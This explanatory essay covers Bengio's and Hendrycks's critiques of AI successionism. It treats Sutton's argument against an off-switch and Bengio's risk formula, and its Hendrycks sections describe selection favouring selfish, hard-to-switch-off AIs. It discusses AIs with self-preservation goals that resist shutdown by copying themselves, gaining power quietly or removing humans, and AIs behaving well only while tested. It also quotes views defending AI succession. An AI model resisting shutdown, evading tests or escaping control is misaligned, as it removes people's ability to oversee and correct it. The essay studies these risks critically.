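# Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks against AI researchers who welcome human replacement

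## The view they criticize: AI as humanity's rightful successor

Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks are AI researchers known for warning that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Since 2023, both have criticized colleagues who believe machines may rightly replace humanity. Bengio fears that a few such people could deliberately give a powerful AI the goal of preserving itself. Hendrycks argues that competition would shape AI successors, so they would be neither humanity's kin nor an improvement on it.

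Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to take over from humans as the leading form of intelligence. Successionists usually have in mind superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The journalist David Price called them "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025. Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Price had known only optimists, who thought it was easy to align AI with human interests, and "doomers", who wanted a time-out. The cheerful apocalyptics expected machines to displace humanity and did not see this as a problem.

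Writers define the term differently. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), applies it to those who see AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides a larger group. Torres writes that many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but want the biological species to be supplanted by "posthumans", people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. Some of the best-known successionists predict a takeover by either AIs or enhanced humans and have little preference between the two.

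### Prediction, acceptance and endorsement

Debates about succession often conflate three claims: that AIs will replace humans as the leading intelligence (prediction), that people should not resist this (acceptance), and that replacement would be good (endorsement). Someone can believe the prediction and still try to prevent the outcome, as many people who warn about AI do. People may argue for acceptance because they think resistance is futile or because they think it would wrong the machines.

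People can predict that AI will rule humanity, and accept it, without endorsing it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who held this view. He told her that a superintelligence would end up ruling humanity, that nobody could stop this now, and that it was "not my preferred outcome". He was more afraid that everyone might die.

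### Descendants, free minds and worthy successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made all three claims in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He noted that for most of the history of life, genes were the main carrier of information from one generation to the next. Humans added culture, which passes on knowledge through speech, writing and tools. Moravec reasoned that once machines can maintain and improve themselves, culture will no longer depend on the bodies that genes build. He wrote that the genes, after four billion years of arms race, "have finally outsmarted themselves" (quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*). He expected the machines, which he called "the children of our minds", to seek their own fortunes while humanity faded away like an aged parent, and he thought this a reason for pride.

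Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended a similar view in 2015 in an argument with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, recounts it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds be free rather than try to stop or enslave them, the result will almost certainly be good. Musk asked how Page could be so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of speciesism, which means giving a being more moral weight only because of its species. Page accepted and endorsed succession, and the word "natural" suggests that he expected it too. His optimism did not depend on anyone choosing the machines' values well, and Musk challenged him on this point. Tegmark was recalling a conversation at a party, so the exact wording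 may not be reliable.

Musk has since moved somewhat toward his old opponent's view. For years he had warned that humanity might be a "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software). On October 5, 2026, he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition" for such a bootloader. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many readers, among them the AI critic Gary Marcus, took this as a call to replace humans. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk still has concerns about AI safety. In the post, Musk endorsed the spread of superintelligence but did not say what should happen to the people who built it.

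Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose group developed an influential kind of neural network in the 1990s, has said that humans will not remain the crown of creation. He has said this is all right because there is grandeur in being a small part of a process that leads the universe from lower to higher complexity. He accepts the outcome he predicts and offers something closer to consolation for it. He praises the process, but it would be a stretch to infer that he wants humans to go.

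Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would welcome only a "worthy successor," his term for an AI so valuable in itself that humans could rightly give way to it. At a symposium he organized in New York in September 2025, which Samuel attended for Vox, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. The flame was his image for the capacity for experience and moral value, perhaps the rarest thing in the universe. On this view, humanity matters because it carries the flame. If AI could carry it further, with forms of bliss and value that humans cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? He thought it parochial to tie all moral aspiration to "23 chromosomes." His argument does not rest on a prediction, and it does not support handing the world to a superintelligence that felt nothing, because that would lose the consciousness he wants to spread.

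A more practical argument comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. A 2026 essay in its newsletter recommends handing control to AIs that reflect philosophically on morality, because such AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people, much smarter, and quicker at the hard decisions that an intelligence explosion (a period in which AIs rapidly improve AI) would force on whoever is in charge. On this account, keeping humans in control would be much worse. The argument is about who would make better decisions, not about cosmic evolution, and it depends on the forecast that people can build AIs of that character and recognize them when they have.

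### Sutton's case

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta has argued for succession more fully than any of these, and critics take his argument seriously partly because of his standing in the field. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award for it. He has asked why those who are smartest should not become powerful. The question puts the burden of proof on people who want humans to stay in charge, who must give a reason other than that humans are human.

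Sutton gave talks on the subject in 2023. Truthdig quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" succession. He took a milder position at a University of Toronto conference that year. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He argued that people with differing goals mostly live together peacefully, so AIs with their own goals need not be catastrophic. He said that some AIs should be more like citizens than tools and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical, though he exempted systems such as self-driving cars. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, on the same panel, added that there are "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That claim is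 hard to reconcile with the number of species that humans have driven to extinction, mostly without meaning to.

In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argued in four steps that succession "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans" is inevitable. First, he said, no government or organization speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time.

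The last step is the weak point because intelligence is only one source of power, and those who build AIs may limit how much power they hand over. Sutton would answer from his first step that, without a common authority, somebody will hand over more. Even if every step holds, the conclusion covers a wide range of futures, including some in which enhanced people are in charge. Sutton told Patel that some of these outcomes could be good and others bad. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical commentary, grants him this point but still calls him a successionist.

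Sutton welcomes the change for different reasons. He told Patel that plants, animals and people are replicators, which make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. AIs, he said, belong to an "age of design", in which intelligent beings understand how they work, can change it, and design others in turn. He ranks this transition with the formation of stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe. In *The future of AI*, a lecture abstract, he asks people to meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

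He then compares AIs with children, and his moral argument rests mainly on this comparison. Humans give rise to AIs, he argues, as parents give rise to children. Sutton considers it "our choice" whether to count AIs as part of humanity. People can call them offspring and celebrate their achievements, or call them strangers and be horrified. He admitted to Patel that it is odd for so strong a feeling to be a choice. In his view, those who choose to see AIs as offspring should act as good parents do, teaching general principles and accepting that the young will "come up with different values that seem strange" to their elders. Sutton asked Price, in remarks that Landymore repeats, whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. He complained that much of the discussion about AI simply assumes that people want such a button.

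Most parents would indeed refuse it, but they would do so knowing that a child has feelings and a life to lose, that it will grow up with roughly human motives, and that no single child can overpower everyone else. Societies also use police and courts to restrain grown children who do serious harm. Sutton would have to show that AIs resemble children in these respects. Calling them offspring cannot show this, because the word changes how people feel about an AI without changing how it behaves. Hendrycks goes further and argues that competition would make AIs unlike kin.

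Patel similarly objected that the Nazis were human, yet nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis merely because they were family. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who governs or who controls nuclear weapons, and that attitudes to succession depend on how one rates the present, which he rates "pretty bad". Patel answered that people in tsarist Russia also had good reason to want change, but should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but said they should avoid feeling entitled because they were here first. He also said that any change should be voluntary, not imposed. That condition is hard to reconcile with the advice not to resist, since a change is voluntary only if people are free to refuse it.

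Sutton's politics may explain how he reconciles the two. He distrusts central control of AI for the same reasons he distrusts central control of people. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he says calls for such control are rooted in fear, and that the authorities who exercised it could turn authoritarian. He recommends decentralized cooperation among people and AIs. On this reading, "do not resist" is mainly advice against building a global authority to hold AIs down. It leaves open what someone who wants no part in the succession should do.

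Sutton's most recent remarks are his mildest. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), one of the hosts asked whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company, Oak Lab, succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," he said, and predicted that the world would become more exciting for humans. He was talking to investors about a start-up, which gave him a reason not to predict the end of human primacy. He also withdrew nothing, since humans could remain relevant in a world that AIs lead. In 2025 he had told Patel that future AIs "may not be replicated at all", but he now expected people to copy trained robots and let the copies go on learning, which would mean that the age of design still involved plenty of replication.

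Sutton predicts without reservation that AI will succeed humanity. He accepts this provided the change is voluntary, but he endorses it only conditionally. He told Price that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their passing "would be OK".

### How many people hold the view

The evidence for how many people hold this view is mostly testimony. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer and critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that many AI researchers regard the preference for people over AI as a "mind virus". He said that the people who believe humans should get out of the way are few but hold "stations of great influence". Samuel, writing for Vox, denies that the view is fringe. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI came to Faggella's symposium, as did staff of think tanks that shape US policy on AI. A researcher from a major AI company told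 her over drinks that he was "okay with it" if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them. She also names Guillaume Verdon, founder of the effective accelerationism movement, who has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen has listed its thinkers among his "patron saints".

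These accounts are compatible, because Lanier is talking about how many people hold the view and Samuel mostly about how well placed they are. But an invitation-only meeting on worthy successors attracts people who like the idea, and some attend to argue against it. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool. Other witnesses describe something vaguer than successionism. Teslo, three weeks after moving to San Francisco, found that many people there saw yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, which may mean only that they feared the others more. The writer Jasmine Sun, in a June 2026 interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarizes, said that prominent people cannot even agree that humans should stay in control. None of these witnesses sampled AI researchers or asked them all the same question, so their accounts show that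 successionists work in the leading companies but not what share of the staff they make up.

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll that asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures AI companies describe as success, in which nobody goes extinct. About 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. 72% opposed legal rights for AI, a modest step toward the citizenship Sutton has in mind. Sutton says succession should be voluntary, but most Americans currently reject it.

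## Bengio: a few people who welcome replacement could be enough

Bengio's case against successionists is mostly about what a few of them might do, and it depends little on whether they are right about the moral worth of machines. He fears that if one of them gave a powerful AI the goal of surviving, people might be unable to switch it off. He developed the argument in 2023 and 2024, starting with a different kind of culprit.

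### From "genocidal humans" to people who would welcome AI overlords

In his May 2023 blog post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He argued that the simplest way to get one is for somebody to build it on purpose, and that "one or a few genocidal humans" would be enough once the method is widely available. He had in mind the usual sources of violence (anger at injustice, hatred bred by racism or religious cults, sociopathy and psychotic episodes) and did not mention successionists. He feared that AI would give people in these states the means to harm humanity as a whole, which they rarely have now.

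Elsewhere in the post, Bengio came closer to describing researchers who welcome replacement. He wrote that many researchers like the idea of building human-like entities with emotions and even consciousness, and recalled the horror stories in which a scientist feels "a kind of parental emotion" towards such a creation and things end badly. He worried that these researchers would give their creations as much autonomy as people have, although the machines could soon be far more intelligent. Evolution gave every animal a strong survival instinct, which did limited damage because no single animal has massive destructive power. A superintelligence might have that power, so he wanted designers to leave survival instincts out and concluded that AIs "should not be like us at all". He also cited Hendrycks's paper on evolutionary pressure as describing another route to rogue AI.

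Sutton recommends a parental attitude toward AI, which Bengio treats as a hazard. On the World Economic Forum's podcast Radio Davos, Bengio agreed that training an AI is rather like educating a child or a young animal. He gave the example of a cute baby tiger, which may grow up to be friendly or dangerous, and nobody can tell in advance which.

A month after the first post, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that AIs designed in our image would certainly have a self-preservation goal, and that making them would amount to creating a new species. In answer to the suggestion that people could simply program AIs as tools, he asked how anyone could be sure that nobody would program one with a survival goal. He did not yet say who might want to. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023, he described the researchers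 who disagreed about AI risk as colleagues who "share humanist values", and attributed much of the disagreement to cognitive biases, such as the wish to see one's own work as good.

That autumn, the journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Bengio for *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*. Bengio said a small minority want AIs that are smarter than humans and independent of them, with their own interests and self-preservation. When Lovely brought up Larry Page's charge of speciesism, Bengio replied that Richard Sutton had made the same arguments, and that "it gives me the creeps". He thought the law should treat building such AIs as it treats human cloning. The crime, he said, would be to bring about, or work towards, AI systems that could overpower people and "have their own self interest by design". Such a law could send engineers to prison for trying to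 build these systems, while still allowing Page and Sutton to defend succession.

His best-known statement of the argument is in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, a July 2024 post. Replying to people who expect a superintelligence to be kind, he asked where a strong self-preservation goal would come from. He wrote that it might simply be a "gift" from a few people "who would welcome AI overlords", and suggested that they might value intelligence above humanity. He didn't name anyone this time. Twice more in the post, he wrote that the simplest explanation for why an AI might have a dangerous goal is that a human gave it one.

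Bengio made the point in a September 2024 interview with CNBC, which appeared that November and which NBC Philadelphia carried as *AI systems could 'turn against humans'*. He said some people might be happy to see machines replace humanity: "it's a fringe, but these people can have a lot of power". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) wrote that releasing a self-preserving AI "may in fact be desirable" to people who would like superintelligent entities to replace humanity. They cited an earlier paper by Hendrycks and two colleagues as evidence that such people exist. Bengio does not estimate how many there are.

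### The argument premise by premise

The first premise is that somebody wants machines to take over, or at least to have lives of their own. The word "gift" matters because a person can give an AI a survival goal without hating anyone. This distinguishes successionists from the genocidal humans Bengio described in his May 2023 post. He hoped to reduce the number of genocidal humans by relieving poverty and injustice, teaching compassion, and offering mental health care to everyone on Earth. Those measures would not deter a contented, well-paid engineer who thinks an AI deserves to go on existing.

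That person must also have the means. In 2023 Bengio stressed how easy it is to redirect a finished system. People can state goals in ordinary language, and a program called Auto-GPT had already turned ChatGPT into an agent that pursued goals on the internet. In 2024 he stressed that very few organizations can afford to train the largest models. These points are compatible because, as he noted in July 2024, adapting a trained model is cheap and does not need the latest chips. Anyone who downloads or steals a sufficiently capable model therefore has most of what the argument requires.

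An AI with a strong self-preservation goal would resist shutdown, and one plausible way to do so would be to control or get rid of the humans who can turn it off. It would have a reason to keep people around as long as it needed them to run power stations and repair hardware, but Bengio notes that robots could remove that need. Sutton would reply that people with differing goals mostly live together in peace. Bengio answers that deals hold only when neither side can be sure enough of defeating the other, and a superintelligence might be sure. An AI with only a mild preference for staying on, ranked below obeying its operators, would not behave this way, so the argument requires someone generous or careless enough to make survival the AI's first priority.

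Finally, nobody manages to stop the AI. To explain in the FAQ why people might not be able to just unplug a dangerous AI, Bengio cited a list of obstacles by Oliver Sourbut. The AI might gain power too fast, or too quietly for anyone to notice. It could copy itself to other computers. People who depended on its services might also defend it. One could add that a builder who wanted the AI to survive would be unlikely to help unplug it.

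### The risk formula

Bengio turned this reasoning into a formula in the same FAQ, as a poll that experts could fill in for themselves. It has four statements, each of which assumes that society and its regulations do not change in any relevant way:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if A is true, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
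- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong self-preservation goal.
- **D:** if A happens and then B or C happens, existing defences will protect humanity from catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B))(1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. B covers the genocidal human, while C covers the successionist's gift and every case in which careless instructions lead an AI to develop dangerous goals that nobody wanted.

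Suppose, for illustration, that P(A) is 0.5, P(B) is 0.2, P(C) is 0.5 and P(D) is 0.6. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the bracket is 0.6 and the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. Now suppose that every willing builder changes their mind, and that this lowers P(C) only to 0.4 because accidents can still happen. The bracket falls to 0.52 and the risk to 0.104, so converting all the successionists removes only about an eighth of the risk. Better defences would reduce it more. With P(C) back at 0.5, raising P(D) from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the risk to 0.06.

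Even with these numbers, a small minority of successionists could contribute much to P(C). If 1,000 groups were able to build such a system, and each had a 0.1% chance of deliberately giving it a survival goal, the chance that all of them would refrain is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one would go ahead is therefore about 63%.

The result depends heavily on the number of groups. With ten, the probability drops to about 1%, and with one, it is 0.1%. Bengio remarks beside his formula that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability by almost as much. The calculation also assumes that the groups decide independently. Successionists read one another's work and go to the same meetings, so their decisions may be linked. In the extreme case where all the groups go ahead or none does, the probability is 0.1% however many there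 are.

### Would they do it, and could others stop them?

Many people who accept succession show no wish to cause it. The lab employee who told Teslo that superintelligence would rule humanity did not want that to happen. Sutton says the change should be voluntary. Faggella would not hand the world to a machine that felt nothing, a view that gives people reason to be careful about what they release. Counting all of them as potential builders would overstate the risk.

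Even so, Bengio's argument doesn't depend on successionists wanting humans gone. Page wanted people to let digital minds be free, and Sutton thinks some AIs should be more like citizens than tools. Someone who took either idea seriously might well give an AI an interest in its own survival and see this as simple decency. More people could therefore be willing to do this than would welcome human extinction. But Bengio has no example of anyone who had the means to do it and planned to. The nearest example in his posts is Chaos-GPT, an AI agent that somebody instructed, as a joke, to destroy humanity. It shows that people will give such an instruction when they think it is harmless, which is weak evidence about what they would do if the AI could carry it out.

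Another objection is that the defenders will have powerful AIs too, and probably more of them, since most people do not want to be replaced. Bengio agreed in the FAQ that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence would help to counter a rogue one, and he wanted to restrict access only to systems that are not demonstrably safe. He worried most about a sudden improvement in algorithms that would put one system far ahead of all the others. In his July 2024 post he added that an attacker can choose the weapon. A rogue AI could develop a pathogen in secret and release it everywhere at once, while the defenders were still looking for a cure. Human armies seldom use such weapons because the disease might infect their own side, a risk an AI would not face.

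The point about pathogens holds whether or not one developer is far ahead, but the point about a sudden jump is weaker if several developers advance at about the same pace. A lone successionist would then probably have a copied or older model, while defenders would have better ones, so the main danger would be a successionist inside a leading company. In any case, Bengio does not rely on good AIs winning by themselves. He told Lovely that democracies need a "Plan B" of AI systems built for defence, under joint supervision, in case somebody ignores the rules.

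In the NBC Philadelphia text, Bengio says that the most powerful machines cost billions to build and train, and that very few organizations and countries will be able to do it. This is hard to reconcile with statement A, which assumes that a midsize company can afford one. If only a dozen organizations have the means and each has a 0.1% chance of making the gift, the chance that at least one does is about 1%, far below 63%. The argument then depends on whether successionists are concentrated in those few organizations. The guest list of Faggella's symposium suggests that some work there. But an employee who is "okay with it" does not control a company's training runs, and would need either the authority to set a model's goals or enough unsupervised access to copy it. A founder or chief executive would need much less help, which is presumably what Bengio means when he says that the fringe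 can have a lot of power.

### AI without goals of its own

Bengio's technical remedy is to build AIs without goals. He sketched it in the FAQ, where he was confident that people could build superhuman "oracles", which only answer questions, if they were willing to build them without agency. He now calls the design Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop it. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed using Scientist AI to help human scientists, check the actions of other AIs, and support research on how to build superintelligence safely.

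The design is meant to address a problem that would exist even if there were no successionists. In the September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explained how ordinary training can lead a model to try to preserve itself even though nobody asks it to. A model first learns to imitate text written by people, who generally want to stay alive. Developers then reward it for completing tasks, and staying in operation helps it complete almost any task.

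Scientist AI changes both stages. Developers would label most of its training text as things that somebody said, and use a separate format for facts such as measurements and mathematical proofs. The system learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given the evidence. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the best explanation is that they are mistaken. Similarly, a plea to live is evidence about the person who wrote it, and gives the system no reason to adopt the wish. Training never rewards the system for what happens after it answers, so it should not come to prefer some outcomes over others. Such a system can serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that an action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

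Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved that under certain assumptions this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They reason that serious harm would take many coordinated errors across many answers, that predictors which make such errors are rare among all the possible ones, and that nothing in the training steers towards them. The paper specifies what the labelling of text must achieve but does not supply a finished method for it. It also excludes deliberate misuse of an honest predictor.

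Successionists fall within that exclusion. In 2023, Bengio wrote in the FAQ that it would not be hard to wrap a safe oracle in a program that used it to pursue goals. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, which the careers organization 80,000 Hours published as *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he said that someone who wants AIs to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the AI to "fend for yourself", and that this would be as dangerous as an accident. He also described a plan to build agents out of the predictor by asking it which actions would probably achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. This would make the design more useful to companies, but it would also make a successionist's task easier, because they would only need to leave out the safety goal.

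If Scientist AI succeeds, then, successionists will account for a larger share of the remaining danger. In the invented example, accidents alone made P(C) 0.4, so willing builders must have added an independent chance of about 0.17 to bring it to 0.5. Without accidents, P(C) falls to about 0.17 and the total risk falls from 0.12 to about 0.067. Persuading the willing builders to change their minds would then cut the total risk by 40%, to 0.04, compared with 13% when accidents were still possible.

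Bengio draws a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He told Wiblin that because he now sees a way to avoid unintended loss of control, he thinks a small group is probably even more likely to use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. He proposes international agreements to guard against both dictators and successionists. Countries would promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others, and no single party would decide what to do with it. A successionist in charge of one laboratory would then have to overcome opposition from people who do not welcome human replacement.

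In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published in the newsletter Transformer in October 2026, Bengio wrote that he did not believe sufficient regulation would come in time. LawZero has CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), but training a model to rival the leading ones would cost billions, and critics doubt that Scientist AI can arrive before it is too late. So he asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies and join efforts like his. This might speed up his remedy for accidents, but it could also increase the danger of deliberate replacement, because people who would welcome replacement would make up a larger share of the staff at the companies best equipped to bring it about.

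## Hendrycks: competition, not kinship, would shape AI successors

Bengio's argument assumes that someone gives an AI the goal of surviving. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argued that AIs could end up behaving as if they had this goal even if nobody wanted them to. He made the same case to a wider public in May 2023 in a TIME magazine article, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. He also takes the danger Bengio describes seriously. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, repeats the selection argument, and Bengio and colleagues cited it as evidence that some people want AIs to replace humanity.

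Hendrycks's argument has two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls an AI selfish if it tends to spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. An AI that takes over a job and leaves a worker unemployed often counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of a worker. If both premises are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and people will gradually lose control to them.

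### Three conditions for natural selection

Natural selection, in the general sense, is change in a population because some variants leave more copies than others. It needs no genes. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser. Users left Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for the process:

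- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** each new version resembles earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

Hendrycks expects variation because many organizations build AIs and adapt them to different jobs. He thinks it unlikely that a single system will go from incompetence to omnipotence before it has rivals. The retention condition is easy to meet because developers copy existing models, train new ones to imitate old ones, and reuse data and designs even when they start from scratch. He uses "fitness" to mean how widely others copy, imitate or adopt an AI. Accuracy and efficiency raise fitness, but being hard to switch off can raise it too. A company is more likely to keep running an AI that is entangled in its daily operations than one it can easily do without.

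These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks's own appendix lists car designs, musical genres and legal systems among the things that meet them, and people don't fear that any of these will take over the world. He answers that AIs may be able both to act, which car designs cannot do, and to exist without people, which political parties cannot do. Selection will be stronger if there are many different AIs, if new generations follow one another quickly, and if their owners compete hard.

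### How competition could spread selfish AIs

In TIME, Hendrycks imagines a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails. It does this well, so she gives it the whole inbox, then access to bank accounts, then open-ended tasks such as designing the next product. She checks its work less and less because months pass without a mistake, and because rivals that delegate more are pulling ahead. In the end her role is largely nominal, though she never decided to hand over the company.

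The 2023 paper also argues that competition would make the AIs themselves worse. Some firms will tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible firms will only tell theirs not to get caught. An agent with the weaker rule can do everything its law-abiding rival can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. Its owner earns more, so other firms copy it. Armies face similar pressure. Hendrycks describes commanders who are certain they will lose a war unless they give their AIs more autonomy, and who see a 10% chance of losing control of those AIs if they do. They might rationally take that risk, even though it could destroy humanity.

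Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers later moved to deep learning, which performs better but which even they do not fully understand. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence that they will accept AIs that work against them, since an opaque system can still be obedient.

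### A worked example

Suppose that 10% of the agents in an industry are unconstrained and the other 90% are cautious. In each cycle, every unconstrained agent leaves 1.2 copies and every cautious one leaves 1.0. After *n* cycles, the unconstrained share is

0.1 × 1.2ⁿ / (0.1 × 1.2ⁿ + 0.9)

It reaches about half after 12 cycles and 81% after 20. In the example, this happens as long as each company copies what made money, even if none of them prefers reckless agents.

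Now suppose governments fine the owners of unconstrained agents heavily enough to cut the rate from 1.2 to 0.9. After 20 cycles, the share falls to about 1%. The agents are the same, so the result depends on who sets fitness. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly lists the choices of developers, consumers and regulators among the forces that determine which AIs spread.

The rule works only if inspectors can tell the two sorts of agent apart. If an unconstrained agent leaves 0.9 copies when inspectors recognize it and 1.2 when they don't, its average drops below 1.0 only if they recognize it more than two-thirds of the time. Hendrycks doubts that they will reach that rate, because an AI that understands it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. He also doubts that governments racing one another will keep the fines high. His remedies therefore include agreements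 between rival nations to reduce the competition itself, regulation modeled on aviation's, and a delay in granting AIs rights, because rights would limit people's power to decide which AIs spread.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the payment rule matters. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 AI agents that ran on the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Every answer earned 100 units of currency. One market charged agents 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other had no penalty for wrong answers but charged one unit for each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they produced. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with altered copies of the most profitable ones. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second.

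Nobody told the agents how the market worked, so they could not have planned any of this. The second market rewarded brevity but also produced wrong answers, because agents that wrote less also calculated less. This illustrates, on a small scale, Hendrycks's worry that selection for one trait can also favor another that nobody asked for. However, the only harm was bad arithmetic, and the researchers always controlled which agents reproduced.

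### His answer to the successionists

Hendrycks argues against Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton in a section titled "Evolution Is Not for the Good of the Species". He finds their views "deeply alarming" and thinks that many people who hold them confuse evolution with progress, assuming that whatever evolution tends toward must be worth welcoming. He replies that evolution gave people an appetite for sugar and fat that makes them ill when food is plentiful, and a preference for their own kin that contributes to racism.

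The charge fits Page and Schmidhuber, who both appeal to the course of cosmic evolution. It fits Sutton less well, because he welcomes AI as the point where deliberate design takes over from blind replication. Hendrycks would have to answer that competition leaves designers little freedom over what they design. Sutton more recently predicted that people will copy trained robots, which makes this answer easier to give.

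Hendrycks then argues on the successionists' own terms. If the goal is to fill the universe with intelligence, slowing AI down would lose at worst a few colonized galaxies a year, while rushing could destroy everything the future might hold. There are billions of galaxies, so even a small reduction in that danger would justify years of delay. This argument should persuade anyone who reasons on that scale, provided that people use the extra time to make AI safer, but it gives no reason to stop AI development permanently.

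He also argues that unchecked selection would be bad for the AIs themselves. Animals in evolutionary arms races grow claws, shells and toxins, and often end up no better off than their ancestors. Generosity is hard to sustain because a selfish individual in a generous population does better than its neighbours and leaves more copies. AIs might therefore live in perpetual conflict, and would suffer from it if they can suffer. If they could also rewrite their own values, AIs that cared about beauty or pleasure would lose ground to those that cared only about spreading, and over time competition would eliminate every other value.

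This last point matters for Faggella's idea of a worthy successor, because selection would preserve consciousness and value only where they helped AIs to spread. Faggella could accept this and conclude that people must choose their successor carefully. Hendrycks's argument is therefore much stronger against people who would let AI develop unchecked than against people who would wait for a worthy successor.

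### Are AIs our kin?

Sutton's comparison of AIs with children suggests another source of hope, since relatives often help one another at their own expense. Biologists explain this by kin selection, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the condition for it in 1964. A tendency to help spreads when

r × b > c

where *r* is the relatedness of helper and recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5. A gene that leads an animal to give up one offspring for a sibling will therefore spread if the sibling gains more than two.

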